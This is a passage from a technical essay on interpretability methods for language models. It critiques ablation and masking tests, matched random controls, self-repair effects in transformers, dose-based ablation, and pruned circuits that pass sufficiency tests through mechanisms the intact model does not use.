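| Magnitude | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 | 0.7 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 1.9 |
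| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 10.1 |

The most repeatable rankings were among the least valid. Wanda and mean activation ranked the rows almost identically whether they used 8 passages or 128, but masking the rows they scored as unimportant broke the model. Their scores depend largely on fixed weights and overall activation levels, which hardly change from one text to another, so the rankings can be stable even if they have little to do with importance. Eswar and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B.

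### Reading the perplexities

The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6. If it gave the same probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, its perplexity would be 128,256. All seven masks of the most important rows, and the four masks of the least important rows chosen by the simpler methods, raise perplexity above that figure. These masked models do worse than uniform guessing because they give very low probabilities to the correct next tokens.

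Differences between perplexities beyond this point are hard to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 8 million is more confidently wrong than one at 1.4 million, but neither can usefully predict text. Eswar and colleagues advise against comparing values near the largest number the computer can store, which is a much higher threshold. Comparisons used to judge importance become doubtful as soon as both models do worse than uniform guessing.

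The raw gap consists almost entirely of such differences. LRP has by far the largest gap because masking its important rows raised perplexity to 8.32 million. Subtracting 830 or 66 from that number barely changes it, so the gap depends very little on whether the supposedly unimportant rows were safe to remove. In log-perplexity, which is the average loss, LRP drops from first to last among the three attribution methods, and consensus comes first. Log-perplexity also separates the attribution methods from the rest more clearly. IG's raw gap is only 1.4 times that of magnitude, but its log gap is 9.6, compared with 0.7 for magnitude.

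Even the log gap includes some meaningless differences between results that are worse than uniform guessing. If we treat all such results as equal to uniform guessing, the gaps become 5.0 for LRP, 7.2 for IG, 7.6 for consensus, and zero for the four simpler methods.

Masking the rows rated unimportant also did considerable damage. Perplexity rose 78-fold under LRP, ninefold under IG and sixfold under consensus. Average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67.1 per cent to 38.3 per cent with IG, 39.2 per cent with consensus and 29.2 per cent with LRP, which was below the 31.6 per cent for random masking. IG and consensus had evidently found rows that were safer to remove than most, but the masked models compared at the audit's 30 per cent setting were all badly damaged, some much more than others.

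### Four answers to the distribution-shift objection

Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that masking could do damage by pushing the network into unfamiliar states, but argue that this cannot explain their results. Both masks zero the same number of rows, so they reason that any general damage should cancel when one perplexity is subtracted from the other.

Subtracting one perplexity from the other would cancel the shock of masking if the shock added the same amount to both. Suppose the intact perplexity is 10, and losing the important rows multiplies it by 4 while losing the unimportant ones changes nothing. Without any shock, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30. If the shock multiplies both perplexities by 100, the gap becomes a hundred times larger, at 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000. The gap between the log perplexities is about 1.39 in both cases, so taking logarithms removes the shock's effect in this example.

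Subtraction solves the problem in general only if the damage from masking adds equally to the average loss under both masks, which is doubtful. Zeroing an output that is always near 2,000 disturbs the network far more than zeroing one that is always near 0, even if neither carries any information. Because this damage depends on which rows the experimenter masks, subtraction doesn't remove it. IG may even favor the rows that cause the most damage, since its scores measure distance from a zero baseline and the test then sets those rows to zero.

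They next argue that masking by itself does not create a gap, citing the random ranking, whose gap was close to zero or negative. But masking either of two random sets of rows does the same expected damage however fragile the model is, so the difference between them doesn't measure how severe the shock was. The severity shows in the absolute perplexities, which rose from 10.6 to more than 600,000.

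The random gap was sometimes large too, ranging from +0.4 to −3.1 in log-perplexity across the five models. With only 5 per cent of rows masked in Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of random masks gave perplexities of 5,647 and 101, although they differed only by chance. A few critical rows could explain this. If zeroing any one of four rows would ruin the model, a random 5 per cent mask would include at least one of them 19 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent mask 76 per cent of the time. Eswar and colleagues average the perplexities of three random masks, so a single mask with very high perplexity can dominate the average.

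Their remaining two arguments rely on a different experiment, in which they zeroed rows to make models refuse harmful requests. With the LRP mask, the model refused 81 per cent of requests involving hate speech, against 27 per cent with masks that zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The difference shows that the choice of rows within each layer mattered. However, only the LRP mask was built to spare rows that are important for language in general. The intact model refused 49 per cent of these requests, so the random masks reduced refusals, possibly because they left the model too damaged to refuse coherently. Reporting the perplexity of the control models would help to settle this.

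Finally, they note that the edited models still worked, so the refusals could not simply be a symptom of a broken model. This argument is good where it applies. Perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points for the hate and crime edits, although accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 points from 51 per cent. For medical and legal requests, the LRP edits zeroed 10 per cent of the rows, and mathematics accuracy fell to zero. The argument does not apply to the language-modelling audit, where no model worked normally after 30 per cent masking.

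### Matched random controls

A matched random control is the most direct check on general damage. The experimenter masks random sets of units that match the tested set in number, layer and type, using the same replacement value. If masking the random sets does as much harm as masking the tested set, the harm is not evidence that the tested units are special.

Eswar and colleagues ran such a control for the masks of unimportant rows, where a lower perplexity is better.

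| Model | LRP | Random rows in the same layers as LRP | IG | Random rows in the same layers as IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 830 | 459 | 98 | 1,301 |
| Qwen3-8B | 724 | 649 | 229 | 3,239 |

IG passes easily in both models. LRP does worse than its own control in both, so its advantage over fully random masking comes from how many rows it takes from each layer. Its choice of rows within the layers is no better than chance. Eswar and colleagues instead compare both controls with the consensus method's 66, which hides this result.

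Much of IG's success also comes from its choice of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, fully random masking gave a perplexity of 762,286. Matching IG's layers reduced it to 1,301, and choosing IG's rows reduced it to 98. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 per cent of the improvement came from the layers. A researcher who compared IG only with fully random masks would have attributed all of the improvement to its choice of rows.

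The masks being compared also have to contain the same number of units. Eswar and colleagues report that masking only the rows that both LRP and IG ranked in the bottom 30 per cent gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the intact model's. But the two methods agreed on only about two thirds of the rows, so unless other rows were added, this mask was considerably smaller than the masks it was compared with.

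A control may also need to match how much the replacement changes each unit's value. Sun and colleagues zeroed as many ordinary activations as massive ones and found no loss of performance. That control shows that the massive activations are unusual, but not whether the model needs their information, because zeroing an ordinary activation changes its value by less than 1, while zeroing a massive one changes it by thousands. No random set of activations in the network could match a change that large. Sun and colleagues instead tested whether the model needs the information by comparing the effects of replacing the massive activations with zero and with their mean.

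In a fragile model, a single random mask is a poor control because its effect depends so much on whether it includes a critical unit. The experimenter needs several random masks, with each result reported separately or averaged in log-perplexity. If nearly all of them ruin the model, the experimenter has to mask less, because with no performance left to affect, the experimenter cannot tell whether the chosen units matter.

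### Masking in graded amounts

Graded masking repeats the test with more of the model masked each time, to find a range in which the model is affected but still works. Eswar and colleagues increased masking in steps of 5 percentage points. With 10 per cent of the supposedly unimportant rows masked in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 16 for consensus, 18 for IG, 219 for LRP and 40,100 for random masking. Average accuracy was 58 per cent for both consensus and IG, compared with 67 per cent for the intact model. The comparison at 10 per cent is more informative than the one at 30 per cent because the better masks leave the model largely functional.

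The amount masked can also change which method looks best, so studies that test different amounts can reach opposite conclusions. With 10 per cent of rows masked in Gemma 3 12B, Wanda and mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, and did not reduce accuracy. The attribution methods raised perplexity to between 36 and 57. At 20 per cent, the attribution methods raised it to between 71 and 183, while Wanda raised it to 7.9 million and mean activation to about 4 × 10¹³.

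Models also differ in how much random masking they tolerate, so an amount that is mild for one may be far too large for another. At 5 per cent, the two random conditions raised Gemma's perplexity from 19 to 35 and 44, and Qwen3-8B's from 19 to 35 and 91. Llama 3.1 8B started lower but rose to 5,647 and 101.

Even masking 5 per cent of rows was too much for testing the most important ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, that was about 69,000 rows, and masking those ranked highest by any of the three attribution methods or by mean activation raised perplexity above 600,000. Qin and colleagues ruined the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B by masking only five units. Any method that puts a few critical rows in its top 5 per cent will therefore look excellent, even if it ranks the other rows badly. A useful curve would have to start with masking single rows.

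Another way to vary the amount is to keep the set of units fixed and move each one only part of the way to its replacement value *v*:

$$\tilde a=(1-t)\,a+t\,v,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

In the earlier two-cue network, the score was (*a* − 10) + 3*c*, with *a* equal to 11 or 9 and *c* equal to +1 or −1. Moving *a* towards zero by a fraction *t* gives scores of 4 − 11*t* for class 1 and −4 − 9*t* for class 0. Accuracy stays at 100 per cent until *t* reaches 4/11 (about 0.36), then drops abruptly to 50 per cent. The difference between the two scores, however, falls smoothly from 8 to 6, and it falls the same way when *a* moves towards its mean of 10. That loss of two points reflects the neuron's role. Zero masking also shifts the average score by −10*t*, which eventually puts every input on the same side of the threshold.

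A sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the units are important. Plotting the difference between scores instead of accuracy, alongside the same curve for matched random units, makes it easier to separate the units' role from a general shift.

### Tests on unrelated tasks

A test of specificity can also reveal general damage, but some tasks are much more sensitive to damage than others.

In the audit, Eswar and colleagues masked the 30 per cent of rows that IG ranked least important in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 76.6 to 5.6 per cent on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, and from 79.8 to 60.8 per cent on PIQA, where it must choose between two ways of doing something practical. Someone who claimed that these rows complete passages could have cited the larger loss on LAMBADA, 71 points against 19, as evidence, even though IG had selected the rows because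 they seemed unimportant for predicting text in general.

This is partly because guessing scores about 50 per cent on PIQA and almost nothing on LAMBADA, so PIQA scores have less room to fall. Multiple-choice questions can also hide damage. For example, OLMo-7B would have seemed mostly intact if a researcher had used ARC-Easy as the unrelated task.

Running the matched random masks on both tasks corrects for this. Suppose masking the chosen units lowers the score by 40 points on the claimed task and 10 on the unrelated one, while random masks lower it by 35 and 9. The drop on the claimed task is larger by 30 points with the chosen units and by 26 with the random ones, so only the remaining 4 points can be attributed to the choice of units. The comparison is most reliable when the random masks do about as much general damage as the chosen one and neither task's score is close to its guessing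 level.

### Retraining and models that tolerate masking

All these controls leave the model as it is. Another approach is to train a model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR (remove and retrain), introduced by Sara Hooker and colleagues in 2019, does this for input features. The experimenter ranks the features, removes the highest-ranked ones from both the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on data altered in the same way, unfamiliarity cannot explain a fall in accuracy, so the removed features must have contained information that the others could not replace.

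Applying ROAR to neurons would mean removing the units and retraining the rest of the network. The main objection is that this tests a different model. In the two-cue network, retraining without *a* would give perfect accuracy because *c* alone identifies the class, even though the original network gets a quarter of its margin from *a*. ROAR tests whether a network can learn the task without the units, whereas a neuron explanation concerns what the existing network does with them. The difference is likely to be large for single neurons, since a network with hundreds of thousands of units can usually learn to do the same work with other units.

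A recursive version of ROAR removes a small share of the features, retrains, ranks the remaining features again, and repeats. This handles redundancy better, because once one copy of the information is gone, the next ranking can reveal another. But each round moves the model further from the one the original explanation described.

Retraining would also take a lot of computation. The audit used seven methods, two directions and 18 levels of masking, so covering every combination would require retraining each model 252 times.

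In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) asked whether ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to masked input. They masked words in film reviews, rather than units inside the network, and gave the altered text to two versions of Gemma 2B. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than it assigned to 99 per cent of the original sentences. For the standard instruction-tuned version, between 20 and 99.8 per cent of altered sentences were out of distribution, depending on how the words were removed. For a version fine-tuned on the classification task, at most 2.3 per cent were.

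These figures may overstate how well the fine-tuned version handles altered sentences. Each version had its own threshold, based on the likelihood it assigned to the original sentences. If fine-tuning also lowered the likelihood of ordinary reviews, altered ones would no longer stand out, even if the model handled them badly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also trained a second language model to fill the gaps with fluent text that changes the classifier's answer, and judged a ranking method by how few words had to change. By this measure, IG did no better than random selection on the film reviews (45.7 against 44.6 per cent of words), although it was one of the best methods in the audit of weight rows. Evidently, a method that ranks one kind of component well may not rank another kind well.

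Researchers can also train a model to tolerate masking, for example with dropout. Sun and colleagues prevented massive activations, one source of fragility, by giving the attention blocks extra trainable bias vectors.

The objection to ROAR also applies to these models if researchers use them only as stand-ins for an ordinary model. It does not apply if the tolerant model is the one people will use, because the explanation and the test then concern the same network. Researchers still have to measure the model's tolerance with random masks of the same size and type as those in the experiment, since a model trained with a tenth of its units missing may collapse when it loses a third.

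## Self-repair and the units that masking makes look unimportant

A small drop in performance after masking can mislead as badly as a large one. Units may contribute to the intact model's performance, yet masking them changes little because the rest of the network compensates. Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of the network change in a way that offsets the loss. Some of this offset is simple arithmetic, although the name suggests a purpose.

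### Direct and total effects

To detect self-repair, an experimenter measures the same component in two ways. The model computes each token's logit from the residual stream, which is a running sum, so with the final normalisation held fixed the logit is a sum of separate contributions. A component's own contribution is its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter masks the component and lets everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference,

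$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the masked component's direct effect. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and masking reduces this to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, a team at Google DeepMind took both measurements in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They masked one whole layer at a time by resampling, on 1,209 prompts that required factual recall. For most prompts and layers, masking did less damage than the direct effect implied. The team had expected at least as much, since masking also deprives later layers of input. When they masked one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the same token's logit more than before. Late MLP layers that had been lowering that logit also lowered it less. For the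 middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Earlier researchers suspected that training with dropout makes models compensate for missing parts. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads too, on general text and in several model families. On average, it offset only part of the loss from masking a head, but an average over many prompts can hide large differences between tokens. For the same head, self-repair offset almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where masking the head improved the prediction.

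### Duplicates, opposing units and normalisation

One source of compensation is duplication. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the right name to the output in the name task, and when researchers mask them, "backup" heads in later layers do more of the copying. Rushing and Nanda point out that these backup heads copy names on general text anyway, and also do so when given the residual stream that the main heads normally read, although researchers originally took them for a different kind of component. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the main heads, after copying the name, also remove the signal that a name is needed, so masking them would leave that signal for the later heads to act on. They also note that some basic types of head do not seem to have such backups.

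Duplicates can also hide a loss without changing, which is redundancy rather than self-repair. The second cue in the earlier two-cue network does this when the metric is accuracy.

Compensation can also come from a later unit that was partly cancelling the masked unit's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. If the experimenter masks the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1.

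Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. When the researchers masked one late attention head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, offset at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

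Two toy networks in *The Hydra Effect* show that the total effect can't distinguish a duplicate from an opposing unit. In one, a later unit always cancels the first unit exactly, so the output is zero with or without the first unit. In the other, a later unit is inactive until the first is masked, and then supplies the same value. Masking the first unit doesn't change the output of either network.

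Layer normalisation can compensate without any later unit changing. A head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so masking the head makes the stream smaller. The factor by which normalisation divides the stream then falls from *S* to *S*′, and everything that remains grows. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

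Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and *S* is 2 per cent larger than *S*′. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling offsets nearly two fifths of the 0.5 drop.

For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 per cent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Resampling the head shrank the residual stream on 91 per cent of these tokens, mean masking on 99 per cent and zero masking on all of them. Another head in the same model has only the final normalisation after it, and zero masking that head sometimes raised the logit of a token it had been supporting.

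Across many layers, normalisation offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair is 0.5, an offset of 0.3 is 30 per cent of the direct effect but 60 per cent of the self-repair.

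### Masking as a dose

These studies either masked a component completely or left it alone, so they couldn't show whether later units switch on when a signal disappears or respond in proportion to it throughout. The preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose* varied the amount of signal instead.

Their task is to judge whether a factual statement is true or false. Each prompt *x* has a partner *x*′ with the opposite answer, which differs only in the fact it asserts. If the neuron under test has the values *a*(*x*) and *a*(*x*′) on the two prompts, then replacing its value with *v* amounts to a dose of

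$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

A dose of +1 is the neuron's value on the prompt, −1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is halfway between. Doses outside this range exaggerate the difference between the two prompts.

In the two-cue network, the neuron's value is 11 on class 1 inputs and 9 on class 0 inputs, so *m* is 10. For a class 1 input, Δ is −2, and zero masking gives a dose of 2 × 10 / (−2) = −10. For a class 0 input, Δ is +2 and the dose is +10. Zero masking therefore supplies ten times the neuron's usual evidence for class 0 on every input. Mean masking gives a dose of 0 for both classes, and resampling gives +1 or −1.

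In a real model, mean masking isn't always so neutral. When a neuron has similar values on a prompt and its partner, even a small distance from *m* becomes a large dose. The largest dose from mean masking in the four main models was 5.1 in absolute value.

### The affine law

The researchers then measured how later units respond to the dose. They held the masked neuron at a given dose and replaced a later unit's value with its value on the partner prompt, where they had shifted the masked neuron by the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the margin between the right and wrong answers is the later unit's contribution, *E*. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. They found that, for each class of prompt, the contribution of a later unit *r* was approximately

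$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here, *own* is the part of a unit's contribution that does not depend on the masked neuron, and the slope γ measures how strongly the contribution changes with that neuron. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

Adding a unit to the two-cue network shows how a counterweight can look like self-repair. Suppose a later unit computes *r* = *a* − 10 and enters the score with a weight of −0.4. On a class 1 input at dose λ, the neuron's value is 10 + λ and the later unit adds −0.4λ to the score. On the partner it adds +0.4λ. Swapping one input for the other therefore gives a contribution of −0.8λ, which is −0.8 in the intact network, 0 at the midpoint and +0.8 when the neuron has its partner's value. The later unit always subtracts 40 per cent of the neuron's signal, so it ends up supporting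 the right answer only because that signal has reversed.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the judgement. Replacing the core's values with its partner's removed 53 to 57 per cent of the margin. They then examined 81 later units whose outputs most strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Two thirds were MLP neurons, and the rest were single attention-head channels or fixed combinations of values in a layer.

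The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Of these, 52 moved against the core and 16 with it. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

Some of the effects were large. Summed over true and false statements, one Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 when the core's values were swapped for its partner's. On true statements, it restored about 17 per cent of the margin that the swap had removed. In Llama, the neuron chosen for the same comparison made up less than 2 per cent of the remaining margin.

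To check the law, the researchers fitted lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of a unit's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. These doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might have done well. Joining neighbouring measurements or fitting a slight curve gave better predictions than the fitted lines. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight within the natural range. Beyond −1 it levels off, and the researchers don't claim that the law holds there.

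They also tried the name task in GPT-2 small. Of the ten previously identified heads in later layers than the core, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The strongest by far was a head already known to suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. This is useful support because other researchers had chosen the task and the heads, but the result depends somewhat on the fit. When the intact run was left out, two of the later heads lost significance and one head in an earlier layer gained it.

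### Whether the compensation was there all along

The researchers conclude that compensation is a fixed response that already exists in the intact model, and that masking only reveals it. The evidence is good for units that clearly oppose the right answer before masking. But a straight line alone doesn't show that a unit was active beforehand.

The silent unit from the discussion of fitted constants, max(0, 10 − *a* + *c*), is a counterexample. On class 1 inputs it computes 1 − λ for every dose up to +1, and on class 0 inputs it stays at zero. If it adds its value to the score, its contribution is 1 − λ for both classes. It fits the law perfectly and has the negative slope of a counterweight, but it has no effect on any natural input.

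To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to look at the unit's contribution in the intact model. At least six of the 18 coupled units in Llama made no reliable contribution there. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that some units become active only under masking.

A unit that supports the right answer can also have a negative slope. One of the Mistral units has a fitted contribution of about 0.22 in the intact model, rising to 0.39 when the core has its partner's values. It behaves more like a duplicate that compensates for the core than like a unit that opposes the answer less. So the 52 counterweights are units whose support for the answer grows as the core's signal weakens, and they may include both kinds.

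The proportions may also be quite different elsewhere in these networks. The main experiment covers one kind of judgement, measured at a single token, and the researchers chose the units because their vocabulary was easy to read.

### How much normalisation contributes

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that normalisation explains at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation its researchers audited, far below the 30 per cent in the earlier work. They measured how the size of the final residual stream changed in three of the models, with 50 prompt pairs in each. If rescaling multiplies every contribution by a factor *g*, a unit that contributed *E*⁰ in the intact model now contributes *gE*⁰, a change of (*g* − 1)*E*⁰.

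The 4.5 per cent comes from a Qwen neuron on true statements at the largest dose, where *g* was 0.89 and the intact contribution was −2.86. Rescaling therefore explains a change of 0.31, while the measured change was 6.94. In half of the cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change. Rescaling also cannot turn opposition into support, because it multiplies the contribution by a positive number.

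This is strong evidence that normalisation did not cause the changes in the three audited neurons. It doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's earlier finding, because they measured the total effect of rescaling on the logit, to which every component contributes, whereas the audit considers one later unit's contribution at a time. The two measurements can differ even in the audit's own data. For false statements in Gemma, *g* was 1.08 with the core at its partner's values, and the remaining margin was 2.80. Rescaling accounts for about 0.2 of that margin, although it would have moved the audited neuron's contribution in the wrong direction.

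The interventions also differ. Replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text tends to shrink the residual stream. Giving a neuron its value from a matched prompt doesn't necessarily shrink it, and the larger doses often made it grow. The researchers who did the audit say it doesn't carry over to methods that delete a component's output. The studies also used different models, and one examined attention heads on general text while the other examined mostly neurons on true-or-false questions. Experimenters can't use either percentage to correct a new result. It is safer to repeat the masking with the normalisation factor frozen at its value from the unmasked run, as Rushing and Nanda suggest. They also advise against zero masking, which changes the size of the stream most.

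### What a null result supports

If masking a set of units changes nothing, the network can produce the behaviour without their information, at least for the prompts, replacement value and metric tested. This counts against a claim that the units are necessary, but not against a description of what they contribute in the intact model. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that more important components are more likely to be robust to masking.

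Rushing and Nanda are less worried that self-repair will mislead circuit analysis. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation seldom changes which ones belong in the circuit. They expect mistakes mainly in borderline cases, or on narrow sets of prompts where compensation is complete.

Further interventions can distinguish the possible reasons for a small effect. The table compares two cases. In one, unit A adds 1 to the logit and a silent duplicate, B, adds 1 only if A is missing. In the other, A adds 1 and B subtracts 0.7 times whatever A adds.

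| Intervention | Change in logit, B is a duplicate | Change in logit, B opposes A |
|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 0 | −0.3 |
| Mask B | 0 | +0.7 |
| Mask both | −1 | −0.3 |
| Mask A and hold B at its intact value | −1 | −1 |

Masking both units reveals the duplicate, because nothing is left to replace A, but not the opposition, because the damage is the same as from masking A alone. Holding B at its value in the unmasked network reveals A's full contribution in both cases. This puts the network in an unnatural state, since B acts as if A were still active, so it measures what A adds, not how the model would perform without A.

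In a large network, the experimenter first has to find B. One way is to record every later unit's direct effect before and after masking A, then select the units whose effects changed most. The compensating neurons can vary from prompt to prompt, so a set chosen on one group of prompts may miss neurons that matter on another. Masking more units also does more general damage, so the experimenter should compare the result with that of masking A alongside matched random units.

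In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, one of the later GPT-2 heads didn't follow the law, because its response first fell and then rose as the dose changed. The researchers suspected that it received most of the core's signal through another head, the strong suppressor. When they shifted that head and the core together, the later head's response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled.

Results for the models with two core neurons were less consistent. In Mistral, shifting both neurons at low doses produced more compensation than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if each neuron partly compensated for the other. In Gemma, average compensation with both neurons at their partner's values was 0.43, slightly less than the 0.47 from adding their separate effects (0.34 and 0.13).

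Graded doses can also reveal compensation in the output. As the researchers increased the dose in four equal steps, Llama's margin on true statements fell by 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7. Gemma's fell by 2.9, 2.4, 1.1 and 0.5, as growing compensation would produce. But only the first step lies within the natural range, so the later flattening could also come from pushing the network into unfamiliar states. Smaller steps between +1 and −1 avoid this problem. The experimenter can also track individual later units over those steps to distinguish units that were already opposing the answer, which start below zero and rise steadily, from units that the masking switched on, which stay at zero before rising.

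## Masked networks that succeed by a mechanism the model does not use

Masking everything outside a circuit creates a different network, which may reach the right answer in a way the intact model never does. The circuit can therefore pass a sufficiency test even if the model doesn't do the task with those units, though researchers usually conclude from a pass that it does. This mismatch is most likely when researchers find the circuit by searching for whichever units pass the test.

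### Small circuits in sparse and ordinary models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string.

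For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right completion. They could keep or mask individual nodes, which were neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. They gave each node an adjustable score, kept the nodes with positive scores, and fixed the rest at their averages over the training text. They then adjusted the scores to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes kept.

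The resulting circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models (ordinary models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero) that predicted text about equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. Masking only the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits also passed a test of necessity.

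The best evidence for the circuit that closes nested lists came from testing the model without masking. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, so the team predicted that a long list would dilute the signal. The intact model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. This supports the explanation more than a sufficiency score does, because it tests a new prediction about the model itself.

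Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of neurons in an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used the faithfulness score given earlier, *F*, together with its counterpart for necessity, which they call completeness and which should be close to zero:

$$K(C) = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(\bar C)$ is the performance with only the circuit masked.

RelP ranked the neurons by estimating each one's effect on the output, treating the model's nonlinear steps as linear. With RelP, the circuit of about 200 neurons described earlier was enough for subject–verb agreement, whereas integrated gradients needed more neurons. RelP's circuits also did better under zero masking.

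They also tested what some of the neurons do. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons after excluding 12 others by hand. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For all but one group, multiplying the activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Since the rest of the network ran normally, these results don't depend on what a heavily masked network can do. But a factor of 4 or −4 can push neurons well outside their usual range.

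The OpenAI team's pruning search had much more freedom than the RelP search in Llama. RelP ranks the neurons once, and the researchers choose only how far down the list to go. Pruning compares many combinations of nodes and keeps the one that does the task best. In a network with 10,000 nodes, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them, and some of these combinations may perform the task by a mechanism the intact model does not use.

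The OpenAI team recognised that mean masking can put the network in unnatural states, but argued that this should harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for a random mask, but a search can find the rare masks that help.

### What the pruned networks were doing

In 2026, a researcher replicated the OpenAI work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. But several checks showed that the pruned networks worked differently from the models they came from.

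One check applied pruning to a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary task, the model reads "when", a name and an action, and should continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, it should continue with "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that gave the required word an average probability above 95 per cent. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

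Training gave the model no reason to learn the nonsense rule. The model did distinguish male from female names, however, and pruning evidently connected that information to the wrong words. The threefold difference in size is some evidence that a circuit for the real task is easier to find. Still, a 30-node circuit that passes a sufficiency test is weak evidence of a learned mechanism if searching the same model can also produce a passing circuit for an arbitrary rule.

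The replication used zero masking for this test, whereas the OpenAI team used mean masking. The researcher had switched because zero masking usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean masking might have been more faithful. With mean masking, matching a pronoun to a name took around 100 nodes. The nonsense result therefore does not show how easily the original procedure can give misleading results.

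Another check compared attention in the intact and pruned models. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head. In the intact model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed the nodes that direct attention, so the head attended equally to every token, and the circuit left out how the intact model finds the name. The pruned model could still do the task because the remaining nodes carried a strong signal only at the name.

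Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the intact model, but negative for female names in the pruned network. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned network, where it helped to choose the final punctuation mark, but its value in the intact model did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Someone who interpreted these nodes from the pruned network alone would have described something the intact model doesn't do. Recording the same nodes while running the intact model can catch this and takes little compute.

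The researcher also checked whether the circuits contained the 20 nodes that did the most damage when masked individually. The circuits contained few of them, but many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and seemed to act like constants that keep later activations within their normal range, as the massive activations described earlier do. The researcher therefore did not count their absence as good evidence against the circuits.

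These results concern the pruning method. The researcher emphasised that they provide little evidence about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. A sparse model might have simple mechanisms that a better search would find.

### Different circuits that pass the same test

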